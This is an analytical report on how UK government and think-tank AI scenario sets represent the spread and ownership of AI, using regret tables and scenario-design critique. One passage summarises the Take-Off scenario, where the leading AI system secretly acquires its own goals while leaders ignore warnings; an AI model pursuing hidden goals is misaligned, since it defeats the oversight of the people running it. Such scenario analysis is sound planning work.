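# How published AI scenario sets represent diffusion and ownership

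## What diffusion and ownership mean in an AI scenario

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five versions of the year 2030 that civil servants can use to test policies before committing to them. In Transformation Economy, two US companies develop the artificial intelligence (AI) systems most users rely on, and US developers hold nearly all of the market. Models that anyone can download trail the best ones by around 18 months. Much of the profit from AI leaves Britain, which depends more heavily on the United States as a result. In Open Frontier, downloadable models have nearly caught up. US, European and Chinese suppliers compete on price, and businesses cheaply adapt free models to their own needs. Criminals do the same because the safeguards on these models are easy to remove.

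A hospital choosing its software for the next five years might well choose differently in these two worlds. In the concentrated one, it would want protection against a seller with hardly any rivals. In the open one, it could run a model on its own machines and would have more reason to spend on security. The two stories differ mainly in who controls the strongest AI and how soon everyone else gets something comparable. Anyone who writes about the future of AI has to make assumptions about both, and many don't state them. The two British stories also differ in how good AI has become, so a planner cannot attribute every difference between them to ownership. AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks in Transformation Economy, but outperforms them at only a minority of those tasks in Open Frontier.

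In this report, diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from those who first have it to others who can build, obtain or use it. Ownership is legal and practical control over the models, their weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) and the hardware they run on. Adoption is the use people and organisations actually make of AI, which may fall well short of what they could obtain.

The frontier is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so it moves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 with a score of 126. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141. It is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5,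 which scores 150 and is a closed-weight model, available only through its owner.

Lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in a named follower. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro came out on November 18, 2025 and scored 153. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on April 20, 2026 and scored 152, so the lag for that pair is about five months. The follower can also be a rival country or the public. In Take-Off, the British scenario with the fastest progress, the public has only systems that are around six months behind the frontier.

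### Four questions inside one

Control of AI involves at least four questions: who can build frontier systems, who owns or controls them, who may obtain them, and who uses them. A scenario can be concentrated on some of these and open on others, but scenario sets often represent control as a single scale from concentrated to open.

Building an AI model takes money, chips, data and skilled staff. The Government Office for Science expects the largest training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and estimates that Nvidia has 92% of the market for the processors they use. Open weights do little to change this, because a firm that downloads Kimi K2.6 gets a capable model but not the means to train the next one.

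Ownership is harder to define, because one party can hold legal title while another has practical control. In Transformation Economy, the US government steers the leading companies through policy but does not own them. In Take-Off, those companies have merged into a public-private partnership, which decides who gets access. By contrast, a developer that releases a model's weights openly keeps its legal rights but has little practical control. Epoch AI classes some open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma 4, as "restricted use", which means that the licence sets conditions. Those conditions restrain legitimate users such as banks far more effectively than they restrain criminal gangs.

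Permission to obtain a system can change while its builder and owner stay the same. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it also gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Notices on Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* report that Mythos 5 became unavailable, that the company restored it for a set of US organisations after the US government approved, and that export controls on it have ended. During these changes, a British or Indian firm would have learned little about its own access from a chart of who owned what.

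ChatGPT shows how widely people can use an AI system while one company owns it. On July 31, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models reached more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses, CTV News reported. A later Polish news item, Press.pl's *OpenAI*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 1.2 billion. Hardly any of these people could build such a system, and none of them can download the models behind it. They have access because OpenAI chooses to sell it or give it away. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* says advertising helps keep the free tier going.

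AI can also be freely available without being widely used. Capable models have been free to download for years, yet the Government Office for Science finds that only around one firm in four uses AI as of 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms do. In its scenarios, most businesses use AI in the two-company world of Transformation Economy, while only a sizeable minority have worked it into what they do in Open Frontier. At least in this set, wide use is therefore poor evidence of wide ownership.

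Some scenario sets treat diffusion and ownership separately. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the first British set, lists who will own the most advanced models and how people will use them as separate unknowns. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, considered mass use as a factor for its own set, defining it as more than a billion people using AI every week, but left it off the core list because it depends so heavily on capability and competition. (ChatGPT alone has since passed a billion weekly users.) Scenario sets also often combine diffusion and ownership. The 2026 British set has a single factor, "Distribution and model access", that covers the number of companies and countries at the frontier, the price of AI and the gap between open and closed models.

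### How a scenario differs from a forecast

A forecast gives a probability or a date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey of experts whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted a year before. A scenario describes a situation in enough detail that the reader can consider what to do if it came about, but doesn't give its probability. The paper compares this with defence planning, where officials may disagree about how likely an attack is but still prepare a response.

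Scenarios still draw on forecasts. The Centre for Future Generations took its ceiling for computing power in 2030 from an Epoch AI projection, then set each storyline below it by a different amount. A scenario report can also include a forecast without labelling it as one. The Government Office for Science says the likelihood of its scenarios is outside the scope of the work, yet one of its key findings is that it expects the frontier market to remain highly concentrated towards 2030. Market concentration is the factor on which Transformation Economy and Open Frontier differ most, so a busy official could reasonably take this finding as a reason to skip Open Frontier.

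A scenario set is a group of scenarios that authors publish together so that a planner can test one plan against each. Most of the work is choosing which futures to include. Authors usually begin with critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome and are hard to predict. In the British set, one critical uncertainty includes how well open-weight models will perform against closed ones. Whether AI will improve at all by 2030 matters just as much, but the office expects improvement in all five scenarios and treats only its pace as uncertain.

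Many authors then use morphological analysis, in which they list every combination of the factors' values and remove those they judge incoherent. For its first set, the Government Office for Science took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which makes 32 combinations. It tested each extreme against every other, cut the list to 13, and asked experts to vote for the final five. The Centre for Future Generations used a similar method with nine yes-or-no factors, which allow 512 combinations. It removed, among others, worlds with a US–China arms race over AI but no AI able to speed up AI research, on the grounds that governments would be unlikely to race without the prospect of such AI. Because these removals depend on judgement, a reader who disagrees with them may find that the set leaves out the future they worry about.

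*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) traces the scenario method to the 1950s and to military planning, public policy and business strategy. It counts about two computing papers a year that applied the method to emerging technologies between 2015 and 2020, and 40 in total from 2022 to 2024. Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* surveyed the tools for thinking about AI's future and concluded that none predicts it reliably, though they can widen the range of futures that people consider. One early attempt, Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like" (2021), followed a single timeline. The British government drew up its first set of scenarios in 2023, published it in April 2025, and followed it with a second in June 2026. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presented the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios in July 2025.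 While writing them, the Centre changed one ending to show a more dispersed field of developers, after the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released competitive open-weight models.

### One fact in four encodings

An encoding is the form in which a scenario set represents a factor. The table shows four encodings of one fact, that open models trail closed ones.

| Encoding | What it is | "Open models trail closed ones" in this form |
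|---|---|---|
| Scored axis | A scale between two extremes, on which each scenario has a score | A score below the top of the Government Office for Science axis, where open and closed models are "similarly capable" |
| Yes-or-no parameter | A condition that a scenario either meets or fails | "No" to the question whether the public can download a model above a set size |
| Background assumption | A condition that is the same in every scenario of a set, whether stated or not | Closed models lead in every scenario, so the reader never sees a world where they do not |
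| Number | A quantity with a unit | Four months behind on average since January 2026, by Epoch AI's index |

The scored axis allows for degrees, which suits a fact like the length of the lag. But the British axis also covers price and the number of competitors, so a reader cannot infer how long the lag is from a middling score.

A yes-or-no parameter is easier to check, provided that its condition matches what it is meant to measure. The Centre for Future Generations answers "yes" to powerful open-weight models if the public can download at least one model trained with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, roughly 170 times less, so it counts as a "no". But the closed GPT-5, at about 6.6 × 10^25, is also below the threshold. The parameter tracks whether very large models are publicly available, which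 the Centre wanted to know because it was worried about misuse. It does not measure the gap between open and closed models, so the answer would stay "no" even if open models caught up with closed ones below the threshold.

Background assumptions are the hardest to spot because they don't vary between scenarios. In the UK Government Office for Science's set, open models never overtake closed ones, and closed systems drive the most advanced research even in Open Frontier. The office also states in an annex that it assumes the UK keeps its access to the models in the scenarios with high AI use. None of the five scenarios has the UK cut off by 2030, although the 2040 outlooks for Transformation Economy and Take-Off raise the possibility that the US will restrict access. An official worried mainly about a sudden loss of access would have to write a new scenario.

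The lag in months looks the most exact of the four, and for many purposes it is, but it varies with the capability measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, well above the four-month average for general capability, and a department concerned with cyberattacks would want the longer figure. The Government Office for Science also points out that a six-month lag means less when progress is slow than when it is fast, so a planner can learn rather little from a six-month lag in a scenario unless the scenario also gives the pace of progress.

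## How to test whether a scenario set informs a decision

A hospital choosing software for the next five years needs to know which differences between possible futures would change what it buys. Researchers who study deep uncertainty have worked on this problem since the early 2000s, often for water and energy planners. They use the term for situations where people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely the possible futures are or how actions lead to results. They advise starting with the decision and using it to work out which futures are worth describing.

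### Starting from a plan that might fail

In *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, Groves and Lempert (2007) applied this idea to water management in California. They ran computer models many times under different assumptions, then used statistics to select as scenarios the cases that mattered most to decision-makers' choices. In *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, Lempert (2012) went further and proposed that a scenario should summarise the conditions under which a particular policy would fail to meet its goals.

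This is one step in robust decision making, a method that *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* describes. Analysts propose a plan, look for the clusters of futures in which it does badly, and weigh the cost of hedging against them. They then revise the plan and repeat the process.

Lempert describes a water agency in Southern California whose 2005 plan relied on much more groundwater and recycled water but did not account for climate change. Analysts simulated the plan 200 times, varying six uncertain factors. The plan ran short of water mainly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the ground captured at least 3% less of it, and the recycling programme missed its targets. Given the costs of shortage and of overspending, extra investment in efficiency made sense if the probability of this scenario was above 25%,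 and the best estimate was 30%. None of the fixed plans looked robust, so the analysts and managers drew up new ones in which later investments depended on what the agency observed.

*Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes scenario discovery, a technique for finding the conditions that lead to a given outcome. An analyst varies a model's uncertain inputs, marks the runs that ended in failure (or some other outcome of interest), and uses an algorithm to find simple rules for the inputs that led there. A good rule is simple enough to explain and has both high coverage, which is the share of all failures it captures, and high density, which is the share of the runs it captures that are failures.

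These aims conflict. Another of Lempert's examples concerns the cost of meeting a US climate target under 384 combinations of technology assumptions. All the high-cost cases had poor progress in carbon capture, but only 40% of the cases with poor progress in carbon capture were high-cost. Adding poor progress in transport and buildings raised that share, the density, to 94% but cut coverage of the high-cost cases to 58%. A more detailed scenario can therefore give a more reliable warning but cover fewer of the cases that might go wrong.

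The British and Centre for Future Generations sets are stories with no database of simulated failures behind them, so a planner who uses them has to judge how each option would turn out. The same reasoning still applies, as a small example can show.

### Regret, with invented numbers

Regret is the best payoff available in a world minus the payoff, in that same world, of the option the planner chose. Suppose the hospital can either contract for foreign frontier models (option A) or build on open-weight models (option B). In the closed world, a few sellers control all the good systems, while in the open world, open-weight models nearly keep up with the frontier. All the payoffs below are invented, and higher is better.

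| Option | Payoff in closed world | Payoff in open world | Regret in closed world | Regret in open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: contract for foreign frontier models | 8 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| B: build on open-weight models | 3 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

The best option changes from A to B between the two worlds, so the difference between them matters to the decision. Regret also measures how much the change matters. The hospital loses four or five points if it guesses wrong. If it lost only a tenth of a point, the second scenario would hardly be worth writing.

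The hospital may not need an exact probability to choose between the options. A has the higher expected payoff whenever the closed world is more than about 44% likely, so two managers who put the chance at 60% and 90% can both sign the contract without settling their disagreement. Someone looking at the table may also suggest an option C, such as a short contract plus software that works with either kind of model. If C has a payoff of 7 in the closed world and 8 in the open one, its regret is only 1 in each, although a manager planning for just one of these worlds would not have picked it.

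Now suppose the hospital is considering a staff-training programme. Its payoffs in the closed and open worlds are 6 and 7 respectively with training, and 2 and 3 without it. Training is better by four points in both worlds, so the distinction between them doesn't inform this decision, even though the payoffs differ.

Lempert reports a real case from Israel, where analysts used regret to compare four strategies for supplying natural gas. They found that a sudden cut-off of Egyptian gas, though a dramatic scenario, did not change the ranking of the strategies. The cost of imported liquefied gas relative to gas from Israel's own deep-water fields mattered most. The analysis suggested investing in the domestic fields and preparing import facilities without completing them.

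Learning that the difference between scenarios doesn't change the decision is still useful, because the hospital can then go ahead with the training. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) look for government capabilities of this "no-regret" kind, which help in any future and never backfire. In their pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. They treat the ranking as tentative because they had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

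A pair of scenarios can be useful for buying software but not for planning training, so it makes little sense to call a scenario set decision-relevant without naming the decision.

### Three conditions

The worked example assumes that AI is equally capable in both worlds. Published scenarios often differ in capability too, as Transformation Economy and Open Frontier do. Suppose a set contains only a closed world with strong AI and an open world with weaker AI, with the hospital payoffs given above. Either openness or capability could explain the difference in payoffs equally well, but the two explanations imply different payoffs in the worlds the set leaves out, which are a closed world with weaker AI and an open world with strong AI.

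| World | In the set? | Payoffs if diffusion makes the difference | Payoffs if capability makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI, closed | Yes | A 8, B 3 | A 8, B 3 |
| Weaker AI, open | Yes | A 5, B 9 | A 5, B 9 |
| Strong AI, open | No | A 5, B 9 | A 8, B 3 |
| Weaker AI, closed | No | A 8, B 3 | A 5, B 9 |

Statisticians call this confounding. Two factors change together, so nobody can tell which one made the difference. If strong AI arrives along with good open-weight models, a manager who believes the first explanation will choose B, and one who believes the second will choose A. One of them will be wrong by four or five points, and they can't tell which one from the scenario set.

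The first condition is therefore that the set contain a matched pair, meaning two scenarios with the same AI capability but different diffusion. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) reversed a similar design, keeping the activity recognisable while making the AI more autonomous. The study compared the public documents of five Western Australian universities with 15 scenarios. When AI only assisted a person, the documents gave an accountable route to a decision in 16 of 25 cases. This fell to four when people delegated a task to AI and to none when the AI acted on its own. Each type of activity appears at all three levels, so differences between activities can't explain the drop. But each step could change several things about the AI, including its authority, its identity and how many systems it could reach, so the design can't show which of these changes the policies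 failed to handle. Poudyal also did all the coding alone.

The second condition is that diffusion must not vary with another factor across the set, most obviously safety. If every closed world has reliable safeguards and every open world has weak ones, a pair of scenarios matched for capability won't help much, because the hospital may be choosing A for the safeguards. A government might make a worse mistake and restrict open models when it should have paid for better security. One scenario that breaks the pattern, such as a closed world with weak safeguards, would let readers distinguish the effects of diffusion from those of safeguards.

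The thorough solution is a factorial design, which includes every combination of the factors. *Large Ensemble Analytic Framework for Consequence Driven Discovery of Climate Change Scenarios* (2018) used 33,750 simulated scenarios to find which assumptions were most closely tied to high or low costs of cutting emissions. That would be too many AI scenarios for anyone to read, but Mengesha and colleagues built a small version. For each type of crisis, they chose three yes-or-no factors and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. Their factors for loss of control over AI are whether access is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Each concentrated scenario should therefore have a diffuse counterpart that matches it on the other two factors. The match is only approximate, because the team drew on published scenarios and favored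 more severe ones when several fitted.

Some factors may move together. Users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, for example, so a world with open models may well be more dangerous. *N-factorial scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) quotes a textbook rule that if a team finds one combination of two factors implausible, it should merge them into a single factor and look for another. This is sensible when the link between the factors is firm, but when the link is just an assumption, merging removes the one scenario that would show a planner how much depends on it. It seems better to keep the combination unless it is close to impossible.

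The third condition is that a planner must be able to tell which world is arriving early enough to act. Suppose the hospital thinks the closed and open worlds are equally likely and has only options A and B. If it commits now, its best choice is A, with an average payoff of 6.5. Waiting until it knew which world it was in would raise the average to 8.5, so waiting is worthwhile only if the delay and monitoring reduce the payoff by less than two points.

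Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers that planners can observe, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Both measure capability. To act on a difference in diffusion, the hospital would have to watch something else, perhaps how far open-weight models lag or the terms on which foreign suppliers sell, and it would need that information before signing a five-year contract. A difference the hospital can't observe may still justify a hedge like option C, but it can't support a plan to switch later.

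### What the test leaves out

Many people who work with scenarios would say that the regret test misses the point of them. According to Roth and colleagues, Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at Shell, held that the purpose was to generate options people would not otherwise have thought of. The regret test covers only the choice among options. Lempert makes a related distinction between that choice and structuring the decision, which means settling its scope, goals and options.

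Some evidence suggests that the two tasks call for different scenarios. Experts interviewed for *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) found scenarios from qualitative methods easier to understand and most useful for scoping a problem, and scenarios from simulations more useful for understanding trade-offs and making choices. A set of stories can therefore fail the test and still have been worth the effort, for instance because it led someone to think of option C. Mengesha and colleagues make a similar point about the 2026 British set. They think it explores possible worlds rather than what a government must be able to do, but allow that this may be a necessary first step. Once someone has thought of option C, though, the hospital still has to compare it with A and B, which requires a contrast it can interpret.

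The wider benefits of scenario planning are also uncertain. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes the evidence that it counters biases such as tunnel vision as mixed. Scenarios are also supposed to give people a shared language, but *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique* (van 't Klooster and van Asselt, 2006), a two-year study of professional futurists at one Dutch planning institute, found three different ideas of what their scenario axes were for. Although this was a single institute, if professionals working together could not agree on that, readers who only download the report may well agree even less. The test can't show how far AI scenarios have helped planners in these ways, because that requires evidence from their use.

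The most common way to build a scenario set is to pick two critical uncertainties as the axes of a grid and write one scenario for each quarter. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* recommends the grid for its speed and flexibility, and for checking that a policy is robust in a range of environments. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* questions the grid's apparent simplicity, noting that practitioners within the same school interpret it in different ways.

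Roth and colleagues object that a third factor can enter the grid only by replacing one of the first two. They also doubt that the ends of an axis are true opposites. In a published grid on digital transformation, they treated each of the four ends as something that could be present or absent, which turned four scenarios into 16. Some of these are odd, such as a public policy that is both laissez-faire and proactive, but others are ordinary, since a company can combine two styles of management. An axis from closed to open AI has the same weakness, because closed models can hold a clear lead while cheap open ones are used everywhere.

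A two-by-two grid with capability on one axis and diffusion on the other can suit the study of diffusion fairly well. It contains two pairs of worlds, one with strong AI and one with weaker AI, and the worlds in each pair differ in diffusion but not in capability. But the authors must also set factors that aren't on the axes, such as how safe each world is. If they make both worlds with wide diffusion dangerous, readers can't separate the effects of diffusion from those of safety.

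Authors may also choose scenarios to cover as diverse a range of futures as possible. Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg, in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, found that the storylines behind a well-known set of climate scenarios were less diverse than they could have been, and argued that climate researchers should aim for more diversity. Selecting only for diversity works against matched pairs, because the two scenarios in a pair are almost the same. Suppose there are three factors: strong or weaker AI, closed or open access, and good or poor safeguards. The two most different scenarios differ on all three, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

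A set of four scenarios reduces this conflict. It could contain strong, closed AI with good safeguards; strong, open AI with poor ones; weaker, closed AI with poor ones; and weaker, open AI with good ones. Any two of these scenarios differ on two factors, but closed and open access each appear once with each level of capability and once with each level of safety. A planner can then separate the effects of the factors, provided that the effect of each doesn't depend much on the others. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) combines the two aims more formally, with a method that selects a few scenarios both for their spread and for the weaknesses they expose in proposed policies.

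Authors who publish for a wide audience also have reason to want diversity because they can't know what their readers will have to decide. Lempert accepts that this makes his approach hard to apply to global climate scenarios, which serve many users considering many policies. The same difficulty applies to AI scenario sets. The Centre for Future Generations made decision relevance one of its criteria but still had to guess whose decisions its scenarios would inform.

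## The UK government scenarios: access as a scored axis

The Government Office for Science had the same difficulty, because it wrote its scenarios for every department of the British government. It scores each future from 1 to 5 on a few broad factors, including access to AI. It has published two sets this way, and access is tied to a different factor in each.

### How the office built its scenarios

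GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) draws 27 uncertainties from desk research and expert workshops and groups them into five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. The second group covers market structure, open-source models, investment, data and computing power, which don't always change together.

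For each critical uncertainty, the team then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the "controlled access" end, big technology companies own most systems and let others use them through an interface, and each model requires a lot of money and computing power. At the "open access" end, start-ups and open-source developers are more numerous, more people run models on their own machines, and each model requires less money and computing power. The axis therefore assumes that AI spreads when it becomes cheaper to build. It has no obvious place for a model whose owner spends a billion dollars training it and then gives it away.

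Combining these extremes gave 32 combinations, which the team cut to 13 by checking whether each outcome could occur with each outcome of the other factors. This took 40 comparisons. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors could each take either extreme. Experts voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough. The team then wrote the stories and scored each factor from 1 to 5, so scenarios could fall between the extremes. More than 70 experts contributed, but the work was somewhat rushed because it had to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023.

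Neither set includes any new UK government policy, so an official can add a proposed law to each scenario and ask what it would change. This rule also led the office to leave largely benign scenarios out of the first set, because most of the experts thought that good outcomes would need government action. That may be partly why the set has no scenario with open models and strong safeguards, which would have given policymakers little to fix.

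### The 2023 scores: open means unsafe

The table gives the first set's scores for three of the five factors, leaving out use and global cooperation.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| AI 'Wild West' | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 |

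Access is scored on a five-point scale but takes only the values 1 and 5, so in practice it is a yes-or-no parameter. Every other factor takes at least three different values.

The access score is also almost the reverse of the safety score. The two open worlds score 1 and 2 for safety, and the three closed ones score 4 or 5. The correlation, calculated for this report from the published scores, is about −0.94, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. With only five hand-picked scenarios, this describes the set and is not evidence that openness makes AI unsafe. But a civil servant who compares the open worlds with the closed ones is also comparing unsafe AI with safe AI.

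Some of this link came from the workshops. GO-Science reports that experts found open access most coherent with lower safety, because authorities would struggle to monitor so many developers and users, though they also noted that more people could look for faults. The rest seems to come from how the office applied its categories. Misuse formally belonged to the factor for use, yet AI 'Wild West' gets a 2 for safety even though its mainstream companies have fairly effective safety systems and its main problem is criminals who commit fraud and clone voices. AI Disrupts the Workforce gets a 5, and people there regard AI as technically safe partly because companies tightly control access to it. If access helps to determine the safety score, the two are bound to move together. In its glossary for the 2026 set, the office says that axes should be independent of each other.

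Still, the 2023 set had a valuable matched pair at opposite ends of the access axis. Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge both score 5 for capability. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, the open scenario, a chip shortage pushes open-source developers towards methods that need less computing power. Some of them have left the big companies over worries about the concentration of power. The developers combine several narrow systems into agents that can plan and carry out long tasks, and the big companies need a few weeks to catch up. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, the closed scenario, a big technology company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence, a system that can do almost any task. It keeps the weights secret and sells access at a price most people can afford.

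The two worlds need different laws. For the closed one, the office suggests that policymakers require developers to build ways to recall or contain a model quickly. A recall would do little in the open world, where people already have their own copies, and the office suggests that laws there might have to cover anyone who adapts or uses a model. This contrast matters for policy decisions, and it holds even though the scenarios confound access with safety, because nobody can recall a downloaded model, however good or bad its safeguards are.

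### What the 2026 revision changed

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science kept most of this structure but changed what some of the factors cover. It replaced "Ownership, access and constraints" with "Distribution and model access", and moved constraints, such as shortages of data and computing power, to the capability factor, which they affect more directly. The effect of AI on jobs became a sixth factor, labour displacement, so that the adoption score would no longer mix how many people use AI with how many lose their work to it. The safety factor became security, which now officially includes malicious use.

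The new access factor has four parts: market structure, access and cost, open- versus closed-weight models, and capital. A score of 1 means frontier development is "monopolised by a few companies and countries", closed models are far ahead of open ones, and high costs and restricted releases keep the public from using the best systems. A score of 5 means "many companies and countries compete at the frontier", open models are about as good as closed ones, and everyone can afford the best systems. The title no longer includes the word "ownership", but the access and cost part still covers whether companies or governments will control AI.

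A score of 5 for distribution means that AI is widely distributed. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) wrongly says that each axis runs from the least to the most unpredictable outcome. The scores are also relative to what the office thought plausible by 2030. In the 2026 set, a capability score of 1 means AI that writes nearly all code, which is arguably more advanced than the AI in the scenario AI 'Wild West', with its score of 3. Comparing patterns across the two sets therefore works better than comparing single scores.

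| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The table uses the scores from the story headings. The chart descriptions differ slightly from those scores in places, and an annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of the 3 in its heading.

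Distribution now takes intermediate values, which is an improvement, but the same score can stand for quite different worlds. Slow Burn and Augmented Growth both get a 3. In Slow Burn, the United States has only a narrow lead and suppliers compete on price, so AI is cheap nearly everywhere. In Augmented Growth, several US companies make the leading systems, and a shortage of computing power limits who can use the best of them, so a hospital might have to reserve capacity.

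The low scores are even harder to interpret. Transformation Economy, with two dominant companies, gets a 1. Take-Off gets a 2, although the leading US companies have merged into one partnership with the government and the main developers have stopped releasing open weights. The higher score may reflect China's position close behind, or the public's access to fairly recent systems at an affordable price. In Transformation Economy, the British government has to deal with two powerful sellers. In Take-Off, it has to stay on good terms with the US government, which uses the leading systems first and gives limited access to its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK) several months later. The public waits several months more. A British ministry would therefore get access before a British firm, and a single score for distribution can't show that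 difference.

The lags that the office gives in months don't make the scores much easier to compare. The 18 months in Transformation Economy is the lag of open-weight models, while the six months in Take-Off is the public's wait for any comparable system, open or closed. Open-weight models in Take-Off are further behind than before, by an unspecified amount. For the other three scenarios, the office writes only that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed, "partially" in one case and "significantly" in another. It put the gap at around three months at the time of writing, and said that three months matters in a race between developers but is almost nothing for adoption by society. In Transformation Economy, the gap therefore grows sixfold by 2030, while in the scenarios that score 3 it shrinks.

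### Open AI moves to the slow worlds

The link between openness and poor safety is much weaker in the new set. The correlation between distribution and security is about −0.18, again calculated from the published scores. Most of the change comes from Take-Off, a fairly closed world with the worst security in the set. Without it, the correlation would be about −0.65. In Take-Off, the leading AI system has secretly acquired its own goals, and the people in charge dismiss the warning signs because they are in an arms race. Including this scenario helps planners see that concentration doesn't guarantee safety, but the set still lacks a fully open world with good safeguards.

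In the 2023 scenarios, the correlation between access and capability was weakly positive, at about 0.22. In the 2026 scenarios it is negative, at about −0.64, or −0.47 with the annex's score for Slow Burn. The highest distribution score is 5 among the scenarios with the least capable AI, 3 among those in the middle, and 2 among those with the most capable AI.

Three edits produced this pattern. The office lowered the capability score of AI 'Wild West' from 3 to 1 when it turned that story into Open Frontier, to show a slowdown in progress. It turned AI Disappoints, where AI was weak and a few companies controlled it, into Slow Burn and raised its access score. It also merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into the story that became Take-Off. The office says it merged them because they overlapped, since both dealt with AI that doesn't do what its operators intend. But the two stories were at opposite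 ends of the access axis, and they were the matched pair in which the better law depended on who had the model. The merged story is near the closed end.

The office says it used the same methodology for both sets, but it describes eliminating combinations and holding a vote only for the original set. Six factors with two extremes each would allow 64 combinations. In 2026 the office revised the factors and rewrote the stories, listing the closest predecessor of each and marking Augmented Growth as new. The missing combinations may therefore reflect which stories the office wanted to keep. They don't show that experts examined a fast, open world again and found it incoherent.

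The Government Office for Science gives reasons for pairing openness with slower progress. If progress slows, open-weight developers have time to catch up. If progress is fast, this is probably because leading companies have spent vast amounts on data and computing power, which also gives them control over access. The Office then adds a caveat that greatly weakens the argument. It says that a slowdown might not close the gap, that the gap has narrowed despite rapid progress, and that in other markets slower progress has not always let small companies catch up with large ones.

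The caveat seems stronger than the argument, at least for the next few years. Open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier through a period of very fast progress, and whether they continue to do so depends partly on what companies and governments choose. In Take-Off, developers stop releasing weights to protect them from rivals and criminals. They could decide otherwise, as several Chinese companies have so far. The first set also contains plausible routes to both of the missing worlds. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, a chip shortage leads open-source developers to more efficient methods. In AI Disappoints, investors lose patience, many start-ups fail and the market consolidates around big companies. In Slow Burn, too, start-ups collapse and the largest technology companies survive, yet this world gets a 3 for distribution.

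The pairing matters more because the only fully open world is one of the two with the least capable AI. On the office's scale, AI with a score of 1 can support scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". When the office published the set, it already knew of at least one case of AI enabling a moderate breakthrough in AI research, so planners shouldn't rely on this limit.

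The scenarios offer little help to an official who wants to prepare for widely available AI without this limit. The closest is Augmented Growth, where open-weight models have partly caught up, but the office mentions them there only in passing and concentrates on jobs and international standards. A department that expects fast progress and drops the slow scenarios, as the health department did when it adapted the set, has no fully open scenario left.

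Such a department could fill the gap itself by using the 2023 report's "wildcards", which are radical events that planners can add to any scenario as a shock. In one, someone breaches the security of the leading AI company and its models become available to everybody. If this happened in Transformation Economy, the world would have strong AI, two dominant companies and no effective control over who uses their current models, although the companies would still own the means to train the next ones.

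### Slow Burn and Open Frontier

The 2026 set has two matched pairs. Slow Burn and Open Frontier are the more closely matched, because the office describes their AI in almost the same words. In both, progress slows after 2028, a fall in the value of AI companies hurts the wider market that year, and cuts in investment hold back safety research. The distribution score is 3 in Slow Burn and 5 in Open Frontier.

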